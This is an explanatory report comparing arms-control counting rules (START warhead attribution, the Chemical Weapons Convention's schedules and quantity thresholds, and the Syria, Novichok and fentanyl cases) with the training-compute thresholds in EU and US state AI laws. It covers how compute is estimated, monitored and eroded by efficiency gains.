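START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers, so it needed a warhead count for each type of missile. Under the text in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, the count for an existing type was listed in an agreed memorandum. For a new type, it was generally the highest number of re-entry vehicles used in any flight test of that type.

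Counting warheads by tests could overstate what older missiles carried. The Minuteman III had been tested with seven warheads but carried at most three. The United States had 550 of them in 1979, which would have counted as 3,850 warheads at seven each, although they carried no more than 1,650. START's memorandum listed the Minuteman III at three. Designers of new missiles would know in advance that each extra warhead in a test would count against the whole type, but the engineers who tested the Minuteman III with seven did not.

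### Why the parties accepted overcounting

A type rule often attributes more warheads to a country than it has deployed. Both governments accepted this partly because the alternative was to let inspectors look inside missiles, which neither would allow in 1979. They could also set the ceilings to allow for the overcount, so it did not force either side to disarm further than it wanted.

The higher number also had military meaning, because a country can add warheads to a missile with empty places much faster than it can build new missiles. Counting only the warheads on board would miss that reserve. The type rule measures roughly what the force could carry after a crisis.

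The main assumption behind inferring warhead counts from flight tests is that no military will rely on a configuration it has never tested. Some tests of AI models, discussed in a later section, rest on a similar assumption. The assumption is plausible for missiles, since releasing several warheads accurately is difficult and flight tests are hard to hide. But it weakens as a government comes to trust computer simulation more. START did not rely on it completely, because inspectors could check that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to its type.

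Overcounting also gave a country little credit for removing warheads. START allowed each side to lower the number counted for some missile types, within limits. New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile and allowed up to ten inspections a year at the missiles' bases. This count was more accurate but depended on access to the bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. American agencies could still watch missile tests from outside Russia, but they could no longer look under a nose cone to count a particular missile's warheads.

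## Lists by toxicity, use and purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Observers can measure a missile's range in a flight test, but they cannot test whether a tank of chlorine is a weapon, because waterworks buy chlorine by the tonne and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) therefore bases its ban on purpose. It uses lists of chemicals, with quantity thresholds, to determine which plants must file declarations and receive inspectors.

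### The general purpose criterion

Under Article I, members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Besides the chemicals themselves, the definition in Article II includes munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions, according to *Convention prohibiting Chemical Weapons, 1993*, the copy of the treaty on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu. An empty shell designed to spread nerve agent is therefore a chemical weapon.

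A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. The definition covers chemicals of any origin, including natural poisons such as ricin, which comes from castor beans. It excludes ordinary explosives, which harm people through blast and fragments.

The test for the chemicals themselves is the general purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless its purpose, type and quantity are permitted. The treaty permits four groups of purposes:

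- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

A holder must meet all three tests of purpose, type and quantity. An army laboratory with a few grams of sarin for testing gas masks meets them. If it had five tonnes, it would fail on quantity. A farm ministry that kept sarin as an insecticide would fail on type, because sarin is too poisonous to spray on crops.

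The MTCR's rule on missiles meant for weapons of mass destruction also depends on intention, but each exporting government judges intention for itself. Members of the CWC can check each other by demanding a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, which implements the convention, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop such an inspection. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all the Council's members, and neither of the two states involved may vote. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work.

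### What the schedules decide

The three schedules are for routine checks, and a listed chemical can be legal, such as phosgene used in a plastics factory. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists the factors that governments must consider when they assign a chemical to a schedule. Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors.

| Factor | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
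|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity and other properties | "Would" enable use as a weapon | "Could" enable it | "Might" enable it |
| History | Developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon | Not a factor | Produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon |
| Role as a precursor | Used in the single last stage of making a Schedule 1 agent | Used in a last-stage reaction for a chemical in Schedule 1 or 2A, or important in making one | Important in making a chemical in Schedule 1 or 2B |
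| Similarity | Closely related in structure to a Schedule 1 agent, with comparable properties | Not a factor | Not a factor |
| Commercial use | Little or no permitted use | Not produced in large commercial quantities | May be produced in large commercial quantities |

The guidelines set no numerical threshold for any of these factors, such as a lethal dose that would place a chemical in Schedule 1, and the toxicity wording differs between schedules mainly by a verb. Governments must take the factors "into account", so a chemical need not meet all of them, and meeting several does not guarantee a listing. In practice, the scale of commercial production separates the schedules most clearly, since it is the easiest factor to establish.

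### Sarin, thiodiglycol and phosgene

Sarin, a nerve agent, is in the first entry of Schedule 1, part A. Iraq used it in the 1980s, and a Japanese religious group released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It kills in tiny doses and has almost no peaceful use, so every relevant factor supports placing it in the strictest schedule.

Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in inks and textile dyeing, is in Schedule 2, part B. It is not very poisonous itself, but it is an immediate precursor of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. Its role in production alone could have put it in Schedule 1, whose part B lists precursors such as DF, a component of American nerve agent shells. Thiodiglycol's civil uses presumably kept it in Schedule 2, since DF has almost none.

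Phosgene is in Schedule 3, part A. Armies used it as a choking gas in the First World War, and industry now makes it in very large quantities for plastics and foams. This commercial use puts it in the least restrictive schedule, although its history as a weapon resembles that of a Schedule 1 chemical.

One weapon can involve chemicals from all three schedules. OPCW's wall chart *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* gives the example of mustard gas, which is in Schedule 1. Two chemicals used to make it, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, are in Schedules 2 and 3 respectively.

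### Families of chemicals

Thiodiglycol and phosgene are single chemicals, but sarin's entry covers a family. Its members share a core structure and differ in the two alkyl groups (branches made of carbon and hydrogen) attached to it. One can be any of four small alkyl groups, and the other can be any alkyl group with up to ten carbon atoms. There are 879 such groups without rings, counting mirror-image forms as one, so the entry covers at least 879 × 4 = 3,516 chemicals, most of which chemists have never made.

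A chemist therefore cannot avoid the entry by adding a carbon atom to sarin, but a family definition can also cover useful products. One Schedule 2 entry covers a family of amino alcohols with two variable positions and four possible groups at each, which gives ten chemicals. The drafters exempted two that are common industrial chemicals, leaving eight.

Governments also need to know when two samples are the same chemical. Companies often identify chemicals by their Chemical Abstracts Service number, a catalogue code, but a version with a heavier isotope of one atom can have a different number or none. According to OPCW, its scientific advisers recommended that members not rely on these numbers alone and that they treat all isotopic and mirror-image versions of a chemical as belonging to the same schedule.

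### Quantities that trigger declaration and inspection

The convention's Verification Annex sets the yearly amounts in the next table. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a site counts what it produced, processed or consumed in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the year ahead. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it counts only production, in the previous year or the year ahead. For unscheduled organic chemicals, it counts only production in the previous year.

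| Class | Example | The state declares the site | OPCW may inspect the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | At any amount, except for laboratories making under 100 g a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Whenever the state must declare it |
| Schedule 2A, starred | BZ, which causes delirium | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, other | PFIB, a toxic gas | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
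| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Glyphosate, a weedkiller | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical in one plant | Above 200 tonnes of one chemical in one plant |
| All unscheduled organic chemicals together | Acetic acid | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |

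Only Schedule 1 has limits that a state may not exceed. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total and acquire no more than one tonne a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each. By contrast, a company may make 31 tonnes of phosgene, provided its government declares the site.

Inspections also become lighter from Schedule 2 to Schedule 3. A Schedule 2 site gets 48 hours' notice, and inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours. The OPCW chooses these sites based on risk, including toxicity and how easily the plant could start making weapons. A Schedule 3 site gets 120 hours' notice, and inspectors can stay for up to 24 hours. The OPCW chooses these sites partly at random.

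The Convention also caps the number of inspections a state can receive each year at Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites combined. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of the state's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, and a state with 340 or more can receive at most 20. In a state with 1,000 declared sites, inspectors would need at least 50 years to visit each one once. At that rate the risk of a visit may deter some cheating, but inspectors could easily miss a single misused plant.

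### Why the quantities rise with commercial use

A low threshold is useful for chemicals that hardly anyone has a reason to make. A plant making 30 kg of sarin is extraordinary, and inspectors should know about it. Making 30 kg of phosgene is unremarkable, and a threshold that low would require declarations from factories all over the world, more than anyone would have time to read.

The Convention's declaration thresholds are set to keep declarations manageable for industry and inspectors, so they are poor guides to military danger. The IAEA's significant quantities, by contrast, are based on how much material a bomb might need. The threshold for phosgene is 30 tonnes a year, which would fill thousands of shells at a few kilograms each. The drafters accepted the risk that a government could take 29 tonnes a year from a plant it never had to declare individually.

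Two other rules reduce the risk. Each state must report its national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, including imports and exports, so that the OPCW can compare them with what trading partners report. The general purpose criterion applies even below the thresholds, so the 29 tonnes would be a chemical weapon as soon as the government intended them as one.

The class for unscheduled organic chemicals is based on a plant's capabilities. India's NACWC tells companies that such plants could easily be misused to make chemical weapons. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements, and a plant that already handles them would probably need fewer changes to make such weapons. Plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, such as oil refineries, are exempt. Inspections in this class began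 on 29 April 2000, three years after the others, according to the Federal Register (1999), the American government's official journal.

### Three plants on one site

A threshold needs a rule for which quantities to add together. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) give the example of a Schedule 2A chemical with a 100 kg threshold. Three plants on one site make 50, 30 and 45 kg in a year. Together they make 125 kg, so the company must declare the site and fill in a separate record for each plant, even though no single plant reaches 100 kg. If the plants make 20, 25 and 15 kg, the total is 60 kg and the company does not have to declare them.

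The treaty is less clear. It requires declarations from sites "that comprise one or more plant(s)" which exceed the amount, and this could be read as applying the amount to each plant separately. On that reading, the first company would declare nothing, and another company could make 950 kg on one site, in ten plants producing 95 kg each, without a declaration. Under the British reading, the second company would have to declare its site, although 950 kg is still just under the one-tonne inspection threshold.

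A company could still divide its production between separate sites. The British notes define a site as a local group of plants under one operational control, so plants in different towns count separately. But companies below the threshold must still report their figures for the national totals.

Under the notes, production includes making a chemical that the plant uses up in its next step without taking it out of the pipes, provided the chemical is stable enough to isolate. This also limits how narrowly companies can define production. In Britain, it is an offence to miss the deadline without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information. The OPCW depends on national laws like this because the convention places duties on member states, not companies.

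### Mixtures

Many products contain a little of a scheduled chemical. Under the treaty, companies must declare a mixture with a low concentration only where the total weight of the chemical, and the ease of recovering it, pose a risk to the convention's purpose. The treaty leaves the details to guidelines, which the British rules express as percentages. A Schedule 2A chemical counts when its concentration exceeds 1 per cent at any point in the operation, and a Schedule 2B chemical when it exceeds 30 per cent. A Schedule 3 chemical counts at 30 per cent or more.

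A company that processes 40 tonnes of a blend with 29 per cent thiodiglycol has handled 11.6 tonnes of the chemical, more than the inspection threshold for Schedule 2B, but it does not have to declare the site. If the blend had 31 per cent, the company would have handled 12.4 tonnes and could receive inspectors.

The phrase "at any point in the operation" stops a manufacturer from avoiding the rule by making pure thiodiglycol and then diluting it. It does not affect a buyer who receives the diluted blend and could later purify it. Like the 20 per cent line for uranium, a limit on concentration alone ignores quantity. The treaty's wording is a better test of danger because it covers both weight and ease of recovery, but a company's safety officer can apply the 30 per cent limit without asking a chemist to estimate the risk.

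### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in October 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken the last of them out of the country by June 2014. That spring, villages in northern Syria came under attack with chlorine. An OPCW fact-finding mission concluded later that year that a toxic chemical, almost certainly chlorine, had been used repeatedly as a weapon.

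Chlorine is on no schedule, although it seems to fit the guidelines for Schedule 3. It is toxic, armies have used it as a weapon, and industry makes it in large commercial quantities. The same is true of phosgene, which is on Schedule 3. The most likely reason for omitting chlorine is its wide use, both to disinfect drinking water and to make products from paper to PVC.

Listing chlorine would have done little to protect the Syrian villages. The 30-tonne threshold applies to factories, and helicopters can drop cylinders that hold a small fraction of that amount. Syria also had an obvious permitted purpose for importing chlorine, which was to treat its towns' water.

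The general purpose criterion already made the attacks illegal, but it was hard to prove who had carried them out. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate in 2017. The following year, the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation itself identify those responsible. Its team later attributed the attack on Douma in April 2018, which killed 43 people, to the Syrian air force. The Syrian government of the time denied using chemical weapons.

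Article XII lets the OPCW's members suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a breach. They suspended Syria's right to vote in April 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks in Syria. It was already settled that chlorine could be a chemical weapon, so the delay came from gathering evidence and from politics.

### The Novichok agents

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed before the convention existed. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had too little information to comment on whether these agents existed. In March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain. A second exposure nearby in June led to a death.

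OPCW's analysis confirmed that the agent was not on any schedule, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the OPCW decision that later added it. The attack was still illegal, because murder is not a permitted purpose. But until Novichoks were listed, a state could make them for research without declaring them, and the one-tonne limit did not apply. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist quoted by The Wire, said that OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals".

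The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad families, each allowing alkyl groups with up to ten carbon atoms in several positions. Counted the same way as for sarin, each family contains more than 100 billion chemicals. Russia proposed a narrower group, several named chemicals, and some nerve agents of a different type, called carbamates.

Members adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019. In OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), several of the Russian chemicals appear as examples within the Western families. One has its own entry because a group of atoms in its structure does not match the family pattern. A definition that includes more than 100 billion chemicals therefore did not cover a close relative, which is in Schedule 1 only because Russia named it.

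Chemistry World reported that these were the first chemicals members had added to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997. Governments can list only chemicals they know about and are willing to discuss, and for more than twenty years the schedules had left out a group of weapons that at least one member's predecessor had developed.

### Chemicals that act on the brain

The 2021 decision changed how one permitted purpose is interpreted but did not change the lists. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. The aerosol knocked out the hostage-takers but also killed more than 120 hostages. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the convention permits.

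The treaty's wording left room for that argument. Riot control agents such as tear gas must be unscheduled chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. But the treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement "including" riot control, so a government could claim that the police may use other chemicals too. Scheduling fentanyl would have worked poorly, because hospitals need it and chemists could have switched to a related drug.

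On 1 December 2021, the OPCW's members adopted an understanding that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It covers any such chemical, whether or not the Convention lists it, when a police force or army spreads it through the air, but doctors can still inject the same drug.

The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia was among those against. Supporters could say that they were only spelling out what the treaty already required, since nobody can control the dose each person breathes in from an aerosol. Opponents could reply that members were adding a rule by majority vote without amending the treaty. The understanding makes it much harder for a government that voted for it to defend such a weapon. It is less certain how far the understanding binds a government that voted against it, and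 the treaty's text on the permitted purpose has not changed.

### Changing the annexes

Members can amend the convention's main articles only at a special conference, where a majority of all members must vote in favour and none against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change.

Article XV has a simpler procedure for administrative or technical changes to the annexes, and every change to the schedules follows it, even one as politically sensitive as adding Novichoks. The table lists the procedure's deadlines alongside the dates of the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal.

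| Step | Deadline | Novichok proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Members submit a proposal | None | 16 October 2018 |
| OPCW's Director-General evaluates it | 60 days after receipt | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days after receipt | 14 January 2019 |
| Members may object | 90 days after receiving the recommendation | One member objected |
| The Conference, where all members meet, decides if anyone has objected | Its next session | 27 November 2019 |
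| The Director-General notifies members | None | 10 December 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 |

If nobody objects, the Council's recommendation becomes final and the procedure takes at most about a year (90 + 90 + 180 days). The Novichok proposal took 600 days. Most of the extra time was spent waiting for the Conference, which met more than ten months after the Council's recommendation.

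The decision does not name the member that objected. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia opposed the proposal at first but changed its position after other states accepted Russia's alternative. According to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), Russia submitted that alternative in November 2018, and a member objected to the outcome of the Council's meeting on it. Russia then consulted the three Western sponsors and submitted a revised text in September 2019. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records that the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

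One member's objection can therefore delay a change to the schedules but not block it. If consensus fails, the Conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and the result binds every member without ratification. Under the MTCR's consensus rule, by contrast, one partner can keep an entry off the list indefinitely. The CWC's members could more easily give up that veto for the schedules because the general purpose criterion already bans everything that a listing would ban.

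Twenty months is still a long time if a new agent is in use. A rule that relied on the schedules alone would have left Novichoks legal until June 2020. Companies follow national law, which governments may take even longer to update. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes took effect for Canada, one of the sponsors. The treaty sets a single date for all members, so the eight-month gap probably reflects Canadian procedure.

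Members had used the simplified procedure before 2019 to correct rules that were too strict. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison in Schedule 1, is also useful in medical tests. The original rules required 30 days' notice before a transfer of any size to another country. Since 1999, a state sending 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes has had to notify the OPCW only by the time of transfer.

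Schedules 2 and 3 have been more stable. The British notes of March 2025 list 14 entries in Schedule 2 and 17 in Schedule 3, the same numbers as in the OPCW's annotated edition of March 2019.

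## Training compute as the AI counterpart of a material quantity

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, yearly tonnages determine which factories must file declarations. Several AI laws now use training compute in much the same way, giving a developer extra duties when training a model uses more than a set number of operations. None of these laws bans models above the threshold.

### The thresholds now in law

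The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines a class of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and a narrower class within it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's training compute and abilities indicate, but do not settle, whether it belongs to the wider class. The criterion is that its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not in that class.

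The narrower class is general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act as of July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, notes that this matches the figure in Executive Order 14110, a since-revoked 2023 presidential order that required developers to report models of that size.

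| Law and class | Training compute | Further test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP (indication) | Can generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | The Commission can accept a rebuttal or designate a smaller model | All of the above, plus evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
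| Three US states, frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | None | A public report on each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Three US states, large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | All of the above, plus a public safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |

California and New York wrote almost identical definitions but set different requirements. Under the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours. From January 2027, it will also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement.

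Illinois also allows 72 hours. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the third state with such a law and the first to require outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, sees a common state model emerging.

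The EU is further ahead on enforcement. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Four weeks later its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that developers of some of the most advanced models were among the recipients.

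### What the revenue test adds

California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The bill's sponsors responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's law as first signed counted a company as large if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment later replaced this test with California's revenue threshold.

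Outsiders can check revenue more easily than compute, since listed companies publish audited accounts, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company has built. Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training a model with 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A start-up that trained one such model would have been a large developer under New York's first test. Under the present test, a start-up with sales of $400 million would be in the lighter tier, whatever the size of its model. It would have to publish a report on each model, but it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an auditor.

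### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Developers reserve chips before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts and, if the estimate exceeds the threshold, to notify it then.

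When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it may argue that the model does not belong in the class. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on existing or planned safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model still poses the risks its safeguards are meant to reduce. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the class, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

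The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Where the compute figure is missing, the Commission can use training cost, time or energy instead. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

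Designation serves the same purpose for AI models as the catch-all rule does for missiles and the general purpose criterion does for chemicals. The American state laws have no equivalent, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside all three, whatever it can do. California's drafters deliberately left such models out as another concession to opponents.

### Counting the operations

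The Commission accepts two ways of estimating compute. One starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip and *U* the share of that speed used. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations a second, so at 50 per cent utilisation the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

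The other method suits many language models and can be used without knowing the hardware. Compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^23. The Commission uses compute partly because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number.

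The total includes compute for fine-tuning, the further training that follows pre-training. It also includes compute for generating private synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments do not count. If a developer uses a larger model's outputs to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, the compute for training the larger model does not count either. New York's law as first signed covered some distilled models, but the amended text has no such clause.

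A provider's estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent, so a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Commission also counts every operation equally, however precise the numbers are. Chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so two developers who run the same chips for the same time can reach quite different totals.

### A flow of work instead of a stock

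A significant quantity (SQ) refers to a stock of material, and an inspector can weigh plutonium years after a reactor produced it. Training compute is work, and it leaves no material to weigh, only a file of parameters that anyone with access can copy. An inspector cannot tell from the file's size how many operations went into it. Compute is closer to the work that centrifuges do when they enrich uranium, and the chips are closer to the centrifuges.

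Inspectors could count AI chips, because few companies can make the most advanced ones and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that use a great deal of power. But owners also use the same chips to answer users' questions and run experiments, so a count shows only what they could have trained.

Records of use could narrow this down through the kind of accounting that inspectors do at a reprocessing plant. Declared training, declared service to users and idle time should add up to the available capacity, and any shortfall is unaccounted for. A site with 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 operations a second, can do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. An unexplained gap of 8 per cent is enough for a training run at the American threshold, and 0.8 per cent is enough for one at the European threshold. The same run would take up a smaller share of a larger site's capacity,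 just as 8 kg of plutonium falls within the measurement error of a large plant.

The SQ is based on a disputed estimate of how much material a bomb needs, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold is not based on any comparable estimate of harm. The Act's preamble, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as an initial one.

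### A conversion time for compute

The AI equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time is how long a given number of chips needs to reach a threshold:

time = threshold / (number of chips × useful operations per second)

An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its peak performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand of them perform 4 × 10^18, so they would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

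| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

These times assume that the developer has already prepared the data and software and that the chips run without interruption. Newer chips are faster and would shorten every time in the table.

At a site with 10,000 chips, an inspector who came every three months would see a run at the American threshold at least three times, while one who came once a year could miss it. At 100,000 chips, monthly visits could miss the run but weekly visits would not. At a million chips, even weekly visits could miss it. Scheduled visits are therefore unsuitable for the largest sites, where a regulator would need continuous records of chip use or notice before each run starts. The EU rule on estimating compute in advance provides such notice if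 the developer is honest. But a developer that discovers only on the first day of a 29-day run that it will pass the threshold can take two weeks to report it, by which time the run is half over.

California's large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A site with 100,000 chips could finish three runs of 10^26 operations between summaries. Finishing a run is less urgent than finishing a bomb's parts, because developers usually fine-tune and test a model before release. This extra time shrinks if they start using the model internally straight away.

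A developer could also divide a run among several sites if the connections between them were fast enough. Inspectors would then have to add up compute by developer instead of by building, which is the aggregation problem that chemical regulators face with several plants on one site.

### How quickly the threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold margin lasts log 10 / log *g* years. Suppose a dangerous ability today takes 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25:

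| Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time | Years until the ability takes 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16 times | 3 months | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

At the slowest rate, the model would still barely exceed the EU threshold after two years. At the fastest, it would fall below that threshold within ten months. The American threshold leaves no margin in this example, so developers could reach the same ability below it almost at once.

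Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance is falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024, from data up to 2023, that it halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of about 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. A sixfold annual fall is just above that range, and a sixteenfold one would require fine-tuning and tool use to add a great deal to the gains from pre-training. The estimate predates much of the recent work on later stages of training, so it may understate the rate of decline for current models.

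The amount of plutonium a bomb needs falls far more slowly than the compute needed to reach a given AI capability, so a significant quantity (SQ) stays current much longer than a compute threshold.

### Should the number go up or down?

The Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged a change, but the Commission had not committed to one. The July 2026 text still set the threshold at 10^25.

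Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the class is for. If it is for the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers use more training compute, because a model trained with 10^25 floating-point operations is no longer among the most advanced. If it is for models that can cause a particular kind of harm, the threshold should fall, because each year it takes less compute to train a model that can cause that harm. The Act mostly supports the first reading. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that moves as models improve, much as IAEA members rank each other for seats on the Board. But the Act also justifies the class by these models' effects on public health and safety, which supports the second reading, because a model that could help somebody attack a hospital does not become safer when better models are released.

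A regulator could serve both aims with two compute thresholds. One would rise over time and trigger duties that suit only a few leading companies, such as yearly audits. The other would stay fixed or fall and trigger lighter duties, such as incident reports. The EU's 10^23 FLOP figure could serve as the second threshold, although it is currently used to identify general-purpose models rather than dangerous ones.

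### Is compute still a useful proxy?

By early 2025, critics had made the main case against compute thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported the view that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the thresholds. In reinforcement learning, usually done after pre-training, a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for good results. Critics proposed using qualitative criteria, or regulating developers instead of models.

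European and American laws both count fine-tuning compute toward the threshold, so a developer cannot stay under it by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Timing is harder to handle, because a model can cross the threshold long after its main training run. The Commission therefore tells providers to keep a running total for as long as they develop the model. A company that modifies another's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, so many smaller improvements by different companies could add up without anyone having to file a notification.

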